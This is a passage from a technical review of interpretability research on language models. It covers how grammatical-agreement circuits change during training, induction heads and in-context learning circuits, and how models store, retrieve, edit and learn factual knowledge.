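| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
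| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Most of the shrinking was over by step 18,000, and the counts went up and down after that. Despite these changes in size, 18 of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were still in it at the end. Yao and colleagues compare the shrinkage to grokking.

$k_{50}$ counts only neurons at the subject's position, so some of its shrinkage could in principle reflect computation moving elsewhere. With a 70% threshold, the count for pythia-1b rises again at the last checkpoint, probably because the finished model relies more on neurons at the verb's position. But a wider check also found that the effect became concentrated in fewer neurons. At step 2,000, the 16 highest-ranked neurons supplied 12% of the necessity that a pool of 1,024 neurons added to the heads alone, and by the end of training they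 supplied 52%.

To trace how the neurons connected to the heads, Yao and colleagues patched in a neuron's activation from the other sentence and measured the effect, then repeated the patch while holding one head's input from that neuron's position fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons' effect passed mostly through L15 H7, then through both heads, and finally through L13 H7. Many of the number-detecting neurons stayed the same during training, while the heads that carried their signal changed.

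### Seeds that depart from the pattern

Six of the ten smaller models followed the pattern closely. Their $k_{50}$ started between 462 and 766 and ended between 6 and 29. In seeds 2 and 9, $k_{50}$ fell into the twenties and then rose to 48 and 58, though nearly all the earlier neurons stayed in the set.

Seeds 3 and 4 are the exceptions. Training loss spiked in both, around steps 83,000 and 123,000, and their circuits expanded at the same time. Seed 3 still handled agreement correctly, yet none of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 were among the 30 in its final set. Seed 4 lost much of its ability at agreement and then relearned it, but training ended before the new circuit shrank. Its final $k_{50}$ was 255, and that set contained only one of its 35 earlier neurons.

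The heads were less predictable. Four of the ten seeds (0, 1, 5 and 7) had the same leading head at step 2,000 and at the end of training. In three others, the final leading head was in an earlier layer, as in pythia-1b. In two it was in a later layer, and in seed 3 it was a different head in the last layer. The set of three most important heads changed between the two checkpoints in every seed.

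### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a much smaller circuit for the fully trained pythia-1b, made up of L13 H7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons, in layers 1 to 12, detect plurals at the subject's position. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on singular nouns and words that are not nouns. The circuit thus detects plurals and treats singular as the default.

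L13 H7 carries the signal to the verb's position. A single direction in its 256-dimensional output there accounts for essentially all its effect on agreement. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 then act on the verb; three promote the right form and five push against it. Replacing the activations of those five with their averages raised the agreement gap by about 25%.

These 19 parts do almost as well as the full set of layers Yao and colleagues drew them from. Those layers have about 6,000 times as many neurons and score 83% for necessity and 88% for sufficiency. The circuit also works on sentences unlike those used to find it. On 80 examples from Wikipedia text, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. An adverb before the verb ("The guard near the doctors often") cut sufficiency to 42%, perhaps because the last eight neurons depend on a noun immediately before the verb.

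It is only the main channel, because L15 H2 and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal. Yao and colleagues chose some candidates by hand and pruned 21 neurons to 18, without claiming to have found the best or smallest set. They also left out the first MLP layer, because averaging its output at the subject damaged predictions generally. They suspect that this layer produces the information that a noun is plural and that their circuit amplifies and transports it. If so, the circuit shows how the model uses its knowledge that "keys" is plural, but the weights that store this knowledge may be outside the circuit.

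### A stable algorithm in changing heads

An earlier study of Pythia had found more stability. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) applied EAP-IG to checkpoints of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four tasks including agreement. They too saw heads change function. In pythia-160m, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. But when heads lost a function, others took it over, and performance on the task remained steady.

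Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, using the Mary and John task because it was the best understood. In the finished model, the heads that detect the repeated name pass their output to other heads, which turn the name movers' attention away from that name. For each step, they measured how much of the possible effect ran through heads of the expected type, whichever heads those were at that checkpoint. The shares were generally above 50% and did not shift dramatically when individual heads joined or left the circuit.

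Tigges and colleagues did not run this test on agreement, so their result does not contradict the findings of Yao and colleagues. The two studies also use different units. Tigges and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one node, so a fall from 555 neurons to 31 within those layers could leave their circuit unchanged, and they found no clear trend in circuit size during training. At a coarse level, the agreement circuit may also have kept its algorithm, since number information goes from the subject through a late head to the verb both early and late in training. In finer detail, the early heads read number almost entirely from the subject, while L13 H7 also came to read it from the preposition, so some of the number information now passes through the preposition on its way to the verb.

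Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the finished model and then tested earlier checkpoints for it, starting from the point in training when every type of head was present. This is a good way to show that a known algorithm persists, but it could easily miss another method that an earlier model also used.

### Copying from context: induction heads

Agreement depends on what a model has learned about English. A model can also use information that appears only in its prompt, and the simplest known circuit for this is the induction head. Take the text "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage. Ada", and treat each word as one token. The circuit predicts "Lovelace" in two steps:

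1. At the word "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the word before it. That position now holds both "Lovelace" and a mark meaning "preceded by Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer attends to positions carrying that mark. It finds "Lovelace" and raises its logit.

The procedure would work equally well for an invented name, because it copies from an earlier occurrence. It needs two attention layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

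Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form abruptly. At the same point in training, models became much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text, and the training loss showed a visible bump. They proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of this ability. They had causal evidence for this in small attention-only models, but for larger models with MLP layers, the evidence was mostly that the two changes coincided. Tigges and colleagues later found the same timing in Pythia, where most models' induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000, not long before grammatical agreement emerged.

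### From matching words to matching classes

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a circuit that matches classes of sentence when a model learns a new task from examples. Suppose a prompt lists sentences with made-up labels, such as "The bread was stale -> bar" and "What a lovely evening -> foo", and ends with a new sentence and an arrow. The model cannot select the right label by matching words and copying what came next, because the new sentence has not occurred before and an arrow precedes every label. The main model in the study was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 1,152 attention heads.

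About twenty heads in the middle layers copy each sentence's class, such as "complaint", to the position of the label that follows it. That position then holds both the class and the label. At the final arrow, about ninety "reader" heads compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match. Two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, suppress the most recent label.

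They tested the stored class by swapping one example sentence for another. When the new sentence belonged to the opposite class, the model's preference for the right label fell by 2.87 nats (natural-log units, as in the agreement gap). A different sentence of the same class changed the preference by only 0.08 nats. Most of the drop passed through the part of the label position that determines whether later heads attend to it.

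Removing any one reader worsens the model's predictions by at most 0.09 nats, but removing twenty together worsens them by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers has almost no effect. Gao and Gao argue that there are many readers because each has a weak output, with no head directly contributing more than 0.2 nats to the answer. Weak output cannot be the full reason, because amplifying three readers did not make up for the loss of the other seventeen.

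So many heads contribute that the circuit has no obvious boundary. Gao and Gao kept 79 heads active at the final arrow and replaced the output of all the others there. They report that this preserved about 60% of the model's preference, though the share ranged from about half to about three-quarters depending on the labels and the replacement outputs. Keeping a random set of 79 heads preserved almost none of the preference.

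They needed 189 heads to close the gap. With made-up labels, this larger circuit's preference for the right label is more than twice the full model's, because many of the discarded heads reduce that preference. Gao and Gao count the larger circuit as complete, since discarding the remaining late heads no longer hurts. The 79-head circuit is closer to the model by the faithfulness measure of Wang and colleagues, which penalises a difference in either direction. The larger circuit does better when the labels are real words such as "animal" and "food", coming within 0.16 nats of the 2.87 nats of preference that come from the examples. All these tests left the earlier positions intact, so they concern only how the model reads the stored labels, not how it stores them.

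### How the in-context circuit forms

Gao and Gao used checkpoints of OLMo-2, another open model family, to study the order in which three abilities develop. The models first copied a label that had already occurred twice, then held back when no label had repeated, and finally matched by class, but this sequence combines results from two models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, copying and holding back were both present at the earliest checkpoint tested, after 42 billion tokens, and matching by class appeared by 630 billion. In the 1-billion-parameter model, copying was present at the first checkpoint and holding back clearly came later, but matching by class never appeared.

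In Qwen3-4B, a signal that some label has repeated acts as a gate. Without it, the readers mostly attend to the first position in the prompt, which holds nothing useful to copy. To find out why this gate develops, Gao and Gao trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task. When the examples always predicted the answer, none of the six networks formed a gate. The researchers then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated, so that copying in those cases did not help. Of the five networks trained this way, four learned the task, and all four developed a gate signal. Adding or removing that signal only partly controlled the output, and the effect varied from seed to seed.

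Nobody has run a comparable experiment on agreement. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the diffuse early circuit serves as a scaffold for the sparse one.

### Why stable behaviour is weak evidence of a stable mechanism

Training improves a model's predictions, and many arrangements of heads and neurons can produce the same predictions. Once a model has learned agreement, further training can replace one arrangement with another without visibly changing its accuracy. Seed 3 is the clearest case, because the model kept the behaviour even though every neuron in the measured set was replaced.

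L15 H7 scores only 4% in the final pythia-1b, so a researcher who had only that checkpoint would dismiss it as a minor contributor and have no reason to suspect that it once led the circuit. A researcher who analysed the model at step 2,000 would have correctly named L15 H7 as the main carrier of number, but this would no longer have been true by step 18,000, and the model's accuracy would not have revealed the change. A circuit found at one checkpoint therefore needs to be tested again after further training, even if the model still gives the same answers.

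## Where a trained language model keeps a fact

A model can apply one rule of agreement to almost every noun, but it has to learn Angela Merkel's mother tongue as a separate fact. A model that has learned this fact completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". Researchers divide such a fact into a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an object (German). The model reads the subject near the end of the prompt and has to produce the object at the last word, "is", so something in the network must link the name to the language between those two points.

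### Knowledge neurons

One early idea was that a few neurons link a subject to a fact about it. A neuron in an MLP layer can act as one entry in a lookup table, with its input weights as the key and its output weights as the value. A neuron that fires for "Merkel" might add a vector that makes "German" more likely.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues (2022) searched for neurons tied to particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks in text. They used a gradient-based attribution score to pick out neurons for each fact. They then confirmed that the model expressed the fact more strongly when they raised those neurons' activations and less strongly when they lowered them. They also edited facts by writing the vector for a new object into the neurons' output weights.

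Dai and colleagues' method of editing knowledge neurons did badly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* using thousands of false statements, and counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the false object a higher probability than the true one. GPT-2 XL already did so for 22.2% of the statements before the edits, and for 28.7% afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair to Dai and colleagues, who had developed their method on a different kind of model, but the result gives little reason to think that a handful of neurons hold a fact in GPT-2 XL.

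### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng and colleagues looked for whole layers instead, using a form of denoising that they call causal tracing, which needs no second prompt. In the Merkel example, the corrupted run would use the same words, but with random noise added to the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" so that the probability of "German" falls. The researchers would then restore the clean activation at one layer and position and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

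Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single point, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States near the end of the network at the last word also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the network produces its answer there, but the earlier site was a new discovery. When Meng and colleagues restored the MLP and attention outputs separately at the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

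They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recognise the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

To test this, they changed the weights of one such layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP layer's second weight matrix, $W$, as a memory that turns keys into values. Suppose the aim is to make the model answer "French" for Merkel. The key $k_*$ is the average activity of the layer's neurons at the end of her name, taken over many short texts. The value $v_*$ is a layer output that makes the model say "French" while changing its other predictions about her as little as possible. An optimisation procedure finds it. The new matrix is then

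$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the same correction, $v_*-Wk_*$, multiplied by

$$\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

If that ratio were 0.05 for another politician, the layer's output for that person would move by only 5% of the correction.

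The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. The middle column covers rewordings of the edited statement, and the last column covers similar subjects for which the old object is still correct, such as other native speakers of German.

| Edit | New object preferred | Preferred when reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
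| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which matched the average result of the tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that these layers store facts. But a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold the new fact. The old one may have been stored elsewhere, because the optimisation searches for any layer output that makes the model predict "French", however strongly other layers promote "German".

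It is also unclear how much of a fact an edit changes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction, so changing the answer to "The Space Needle is in" does not change which landmark the model names for Seattle. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME scored much lower on tests of symmetry (reversing the statement) and synonymy than on the edited statement itself. Based on these results, the edits look more like changes to word patterns than to knowledge.

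### Recall in three steps

Causal tracing measures which states carry useful information, but it leaves open how the information reaches the answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed its movement in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 facts for each model. On their account, the Merkel prompt would go through three steps:

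1. In the early layers, MLPs at the last token of "Merkel" add many facts about her to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment.
2. Attention carries the relation to the word "is", which now holds the information that the prompt asks for a mother tongue.
3. In later layers, attention heads at "is" pick "German" out of the enriched representation of Merkel.

For the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into a ranking of words, using the matrix that normally produces the model's output. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, it was only 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings, so the layers must have supplied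 most of these associations. When the researchers set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

To test the other steps, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen words over several layers at a time. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%. Blocking the other words had its effect in earlier layers, so they concluded that the relation reaches the last position before the model extracts the answer.

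For 68.2% of the facts tested in GPT-2 XL, the answer was the top-ranked word in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position. Before the attention heads acted, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the heads seem to do more than copy the most prominent word. The exact rank is unreliable, however, because the ranking method is only approximate for middle layers.

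In the third step, attention heads may supply some facts themselves, as well as moving facts stored in MLP layers. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads. Part of what a model knows about Merkel could therefore be in attention weights.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, likewise found that recall combines several independent mechanisms. Each adds to the logits, and their contributions overlap on the correct answer. In the Merkel prompt, for example, one mechanism might raise the logits of all languages because the prompt mentions a mother tongue, while another raises those of words connected with Germany. "German" would gain from both, even if neither raised that word specifically.

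### What *Fact Finding* could decode

Enrichment at the end of the name looks like a good place to reverse-engineer storage in detail. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They studied how Pythia 2.8B stores one narrow kind of fact, whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

The researchers isolated much of the circuit. The first two layers combine the tokens of the athlete's name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport there, and later attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, carry it to the end of the prompt. The team used that head's weights to build a simple classifier that reads the sport directly from the residual stream, and it was right about 90% of the time by layer 6. A simplified version of the network, with no attention after the second layer, still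 reached about 85%, compared with about a third for guessing.

The lookup also needed little context. When the team supplied only an athlete's name, the classifier could still identify the sport, with a small drop in accuracy. In the Merkel prompt, the relation comes before the name, so the model could in principle use it while processing "Merkel". But if the model handles her name as it does the athletes' names, it would add "German" there even if the prompt had not mentioned a language.

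But the team could not explain how the neurons in layers 2 to 6 perform the lookup. The task requires combining both names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, which is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan did. The simplest mechanism would be neurons that each fire only for a particular combination of first name and surname, and then supply everything the model knows about that person. The team at Google DeepMind found three results that contradict this:

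- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers reduced accuracy, so later layers depend on the work of earlier ones.
- Nine facts about Michael Jordan depended largely on different neurons, although one detector for his name should have supported all nine.
- For the typical neuron that directly affected the answer, only about 23% of its response to the combination came from its own nonlinearity. Earlier neurons had already done most of the combining.

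The second hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into a unique code, which later layers look up. If those first layers did nothing but scramble names, a classifier trained on them should do no better than chance at identifying the sport. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The team thinks a weaker version of the hypothesis may be partly right but found it very hard to test.

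The one readable neuron found fires more for baseball players than for other athletes. In a random pair of one baseball player and one other athlete, it fires more for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activity with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responds to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", so it is probably not monosemantic.

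Unlike modular addition, these facts follow no rule that researchers could look for in the weights. A network can spread a lookup table over thousands of neurons in countless ways, and training doesn't particularly favor the ones people can read.

Earlier studies had mostly concentrated on either MLP layers or attention heads. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yunzhi Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searched the whole computation graph of GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA models for the nodes and edges needed to recall a fact. It found that MLP layers work together with heads that handle the relation and heads that move information to the answer. These circuits show how a model retrieves a fact, but not how it stores one. They gave the researchers a way to examine how an edit affects the rest of the network, and Ou and colleagues later followed such circuits through training.

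### Where tracing and editing disagree

Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts when they compared causal tracing with editing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, which is a much stricter test. If causal tracing finds Merkel's mother tongue mainly in layer 17 and someone else's in layer 3, editing layer 17 should work especially well for Merkel.

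Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editors normally use, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then applied ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false object. An edit that raises "French" from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

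The tracing results barely helped predict these scores. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

Much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. ROME scored above 96% on average at each of the other eight layers tested, so there was little variation among them. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The layer explained less of the variation in those tests, but tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which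 is almost the same task as causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where the model's activations carry a fact during a run, while editing finds where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so, which would allow an edit at one layer to override information from others. One difficulty they point out with this idea is that later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters the stream.

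Their result means that a successful edit can't confirm that researchers have found where the model keeps the fact, an argument many studies had relied on. It doesn't show that the tracing was wrong.

### Finding the layers that one fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process "Angela Merkel" before a model can answer "German". They studied 2,000 facts in each of two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their method uses two operations.

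The first, called **lock**, finds the layer where processing of the name can stop. It copies the representation of "Angela Merkel" after some layer into all later layers at the same positions, so the model has to process the rest of the prompt using this fixed version. Processing can stop at the earliest layer for which the model still answers "German".

The second, **isolate**, tests whether the model can skip some of the layers before that point. It uses a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". A chosen set of layers, called a path, processes Merkel's name, and each layer in the path receives the output of the previous one. The layers between those in the path receive activations from the Gates prompt, so any information that reaches other words from those layers is about Gates instead of Merkel.

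A greedy search combines the two operations, always making the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the researchers' own example, lock finds that layer 9 is sufficient. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. It feeds the embedding of "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 5, and the model answers "English". The jump is too long.
2. It feeds the embedding into layer 4, and the model answers "German". Layer 4 joins the path.
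3. It looks for the furthest layer that can use the output of layer 4, and finds layer 8.
4. It continues until the output of the last layer in the path is enough when locked.

Hochman and colleagues looked for a second path by repeating the search without requiring it to finish by the layer that lock had found. Values in the table are averages unless shown as percentages. Layers are numbered from zero, and path lengths include the embedding as one step.

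| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Excluding the embedding, the main path uses about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. Nearly all facts needed more than one layer, which is good evidence against a single lookup step. The title's claim that retrieval is non-contiguous fits Qwen better than LLaMA, where about two-thirds of the main paths included every layer up to the path's last one.

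The endpoints support the older account of enrichment. Researchers have restored noisy states, switched off MLP layers, read out athletes' sports and locked representations in several models. With all these methods, they found that the model assembles much of its information about a subject at the end of the subject's name, in the early to middle layers. The state with the largest effect in GPT-2 XL was about a third of the way through the network, while the main paths in LLaMA and Qwen end within the first quarter on average. These depths need not match exactly, because one is where the effect is largest and the other is the first sufficient layer.

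Further tests suggest that the end of the path isn't a neat storage point either. Hochman and colleagues kept the final Merkel representation for the later layers but replaced everything before it with Gates activations. LLaMA then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of the facts, and Qwen for 56.1%. In those cases, other words in the prompt must also have needed information from earlier layers of the path.

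The Gates activations might have influenced which layers the search chose. To check this, the researchers replaced them with the most recent Merkel representation from the path. The average path lengths hardly changed, but the average endpoint of the second path moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73 in LLaMA and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. So the amount of processing seems to be a fairly stable property of the facts, while the location of the second path depends partly on the test.

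### Backup paths and self-repair

Wang and colleagues had already found that when they knocked out the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this kind of compensation the hydra effect. When they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer could make up for part of the loss.

The second paths that Hochman and colleagues found extend this redundancy to how the models process the subject. For about a third of the facts in each model, joining the first part of one path to the last part of the other also produced the right answer. There may be more paths, because a greedy search tries only a few of the possible combinations.

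However, a path that works when researchers force the model to use it may have no effect in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model normally uses the deeper paths or whether those paths are left over from training.

They suggest their findings explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. In their view, recall needs several transformations of the subject's representation, so an edit can succeed by changing any necessary transformation, even if the fact is stored in another layer. This explanation is plausible, but they ran no edits, and the results of Hase and colleagues fit only part of the explanation.

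ROME still scored above 96% when it edited layer 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Few facts should still need processing at the subject's position by then, unless recall finishes far later in GPT-J than in LLaMA or Qwen. If edits worked by changing a necessary step, they should work well at layers on the recall path and poorly after it ends. A simpler explanation for the result is that edits override what earlier layers contributed. A late edit can add a strong signal for "French" that attention carries to the end of the prompt.

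Redundancy helps explain why tracing can't identify the best layer to edit. If several sets of layers can turn Merkel's name into something the rest of the model can read as "German", no single layer has to be essential. But redundancy alone would make editing harder, since an unedited backup path could restore the old answer. ROME avoids this because its optimisation chooses an output strong enough to override the rest of the model, including any backups.

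A direct test would be to find the path for each fact, then edit layers on and off that path in the same model. If Hochman and colleagues are right, edits on the path should work better. Trying to erase "German" would be more informative than inserting "French", because a new answer can override the old one without removing it.

### When a peak comes from adding layers together

Hase and colleagues explain that researchers using causal tracing often restore several adjacent layers at once, because the effect of one layer's output can be small. This creates another problem for interpreting peaks, since a window of ten layers can show a strong effect even if none of the ten matters much individually.

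In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in masked words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides of a gap, so they hid the subject with masks instead of adding noise. When they restored ten layers at a time, the effects had two peaks at the subject's tokens, at layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. The two peaks might suggest that the model looks up the fact twice.

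But when Guo and colleagues examined the layers one by one, only the attention in layer 0 had a large effect, recovering about 0.23 of the difference between the masked and the complete prompt. No single MLP layer contributed more than about 0.03. They conclude that the second peak is an artefact of adding together many small, redundant contributions.

The single-layer results alone can't settle this, because they are just as small for the MLP layers in the first peak. Restoring layers 0 to 8 together recovered 0.936 of the difference, so the early layers do contain a real mechanism, but they work only as a group. Guo and colleagues rely on further analysis to argue that the later layers merely pass the information along. Their results show most clearly that a peak in a windowed trace can't reveal whether one layer or ten produced it. This limitation also applies to the windowed MLP traces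 in earlier studies. It applies less to Meng and colleagues' finding that a single state at the subject's last token carries much of the information, because that state is a running sum that already includes the outputs of all earlier layers.

LLaDA-8B also differs from the other models in what its early layers look up. Attention in layer 0 carries the wording of the relation to the subject. When Guo and colleagues restricted the subject's attention in that layer to those words, 84% of its effect remained. The MLP layers then look up something closer to "Merkel's mother tongue" than to "Merkel", so an edit made with one phrasing of the relation can fail with another. In a left-to-right model, a subject at the start of a sentence cannot be combined with a relation that comes later, so enrichment has to cover many possible questions.

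Even if editing a layer changes the model's answer about Merkel's mother tongue and leaves other facts intact, this does not show that the layer stored the fact. Similar edits to other layers would also have to fail, but in GPT-J, ROME succeeded at every tested layer except the last.

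## How new facts enter a language model

To edit a model with ROME, a researcher chooses a layer and writes the new fact into it. In ordinary training, the model learns a fact by predicting text that states it, and any weight may change. Developers often update a finished model by continual pre-training, which means training it further to predict the next token in new documents. Ou and colleagues used this procedure to teach models facts that could not have been in their earlier training data, and extracted circuits at successive checkpoints to see how recall developed.

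### Circuits for invented people

The training text described 50,000 people and gave each one a random birth date, city, university, major and employer. Fifty templates per attribute produced sentences such as "Liora Shane Driscoll is a worker at Google." Most people appeared once or a few times, and a few appeared as often as 27 times, for a total of 133,408 short biographies, or about 10 million tokens.

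About four in five of the people were fictional and the rest were celebrities, all with invented attributes. Ou and colleagues could therefore compare completely new facts with "relevant" ones, which were new facts about someone who had probably appeared in the model's earlier training data.

They used EAP-IG to find circuits for three of the attributes: city, major and employer. A clean prompt might be "Liora Shane Driscoll works for the company of", and the corrupted prompt would name someone else. At every checkpoint they kept the same number of edges, choosing those with the largest positive or negative scores. They set this number for each model so that the circuit reached more than 70% of the full model's performance.

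| Model | Parameters | Edges in the model | Edges kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 32,491 | 8,000 | 25% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 231,877 | 20,000 | 9% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 742,996 | 50,000 | 7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 886,597 | 50,000 | 6% |

These circuits only loosely approximate the full models. The one for GPT-2 Small contains a quarter of the model's edges and may still miss almost 30% of its performance. Hit@10, the main performance measure, is also lenient. It counts an answer as correct if its first token is among the circuit's ten highest-ranked tokens, so a circuit could score some hits just by ranking common cities highly.

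### Circuit entropy and the two phases

With a fixed number of edges, a circuit cannot shrink as the agreement circuit did in Pythia. It can still come to depend on fewer of its edges, and Ou and colleagues measured this with circuit entropy. They first turned each edge's score $S(e)$ into a share of the total, ignoring its sign, and then applied the usual formula for entropy:

$$P(e)=\frac{|S(e)|}{\sum_{e'}|S(e')|}\qquad\qquad H=-\sum_{e}P(e)\ln P(e)$$

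If a circuit has four edges, each with a share of 0.25, its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, the highest possible for four edges. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first edge contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each of the others 0.23, for a total of 0.94. A circuit of about 2.6 equally important edges would have the same entropy. For the 8,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, the maximum is 8.99.

Entropy doesn't depend on which edges matter. If a different edge held the 0.7 share at every checkpoint, the entropy would stay at 0.94 even though the circuit kept changing. So Ou and colleagues also calculated how much each circuit overlapped with the final one, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 8,000 edges each that share 6,000 have a similarity of 6,000/10,000, or 0.6.

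In all four models, entropy fell during training and similarity to the final circuit rose, both quickly at first and then more slowly. Ou and colleagues call the fast period formation, when the circuit acquires its important edges, and the slow period optimisation, when the model improves the computation along those edges. Entropy began to fall more slowly at epoch 7 of 25 in GPT-2 Small and epoch 4 of 15 in GPT-2 Medium. In TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 this happened at epoch 1, which leaves very little of a formation phase to observe, so the evidence for two phases comes mostly from the GPT-2 models. Some rise in similarity is guaranteed because the final circuit is compared with itself, so only the pace of the rise is informative.

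A further test on GPT-2 Small gives better evidence that the choice of edges matters, although here it mattered only once the weights had also changed. Ou and colleagues took the sets of edges from four checkpoints (the first, the last, and those just before and just after the turning point) and measured how well each set performed with the model's weights from every stage of training. During formation, none of the sets improved, not even the final one. All four improved during optimisation, but the two from after the turning point ended up 54% better on average than the two from before it.

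### Which facts and which layers come first

The models learned facts about celebrities faster than facts about fictional people. Ou and colleagues conclude that new knowledge is easier to learn when it relates to existing knowledge. That may be true, but the names could also explain the difference. They built the fictional names by combining first, middle and last names at random from fixed lists, so many people shared parts of their names. A model has to learn to tell these people apart before it can attach facts to them, whereas it may already be able to identify celebrities by name. The celebrities' new attributes were also invented, and some presumably contradicted facts the model had already learned.

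The circuits also did worse on facts about people who appeared only once. When Ou and colleagues tested a circuit found with rare facts on frequent ones, it did about as well as a circuit found with frequent facts, but circuits found with frequent facts did relatively badly on rare ones. It seems that the same route can retrieve both kinds of fact, and that the model had not learned enough about the rare people.

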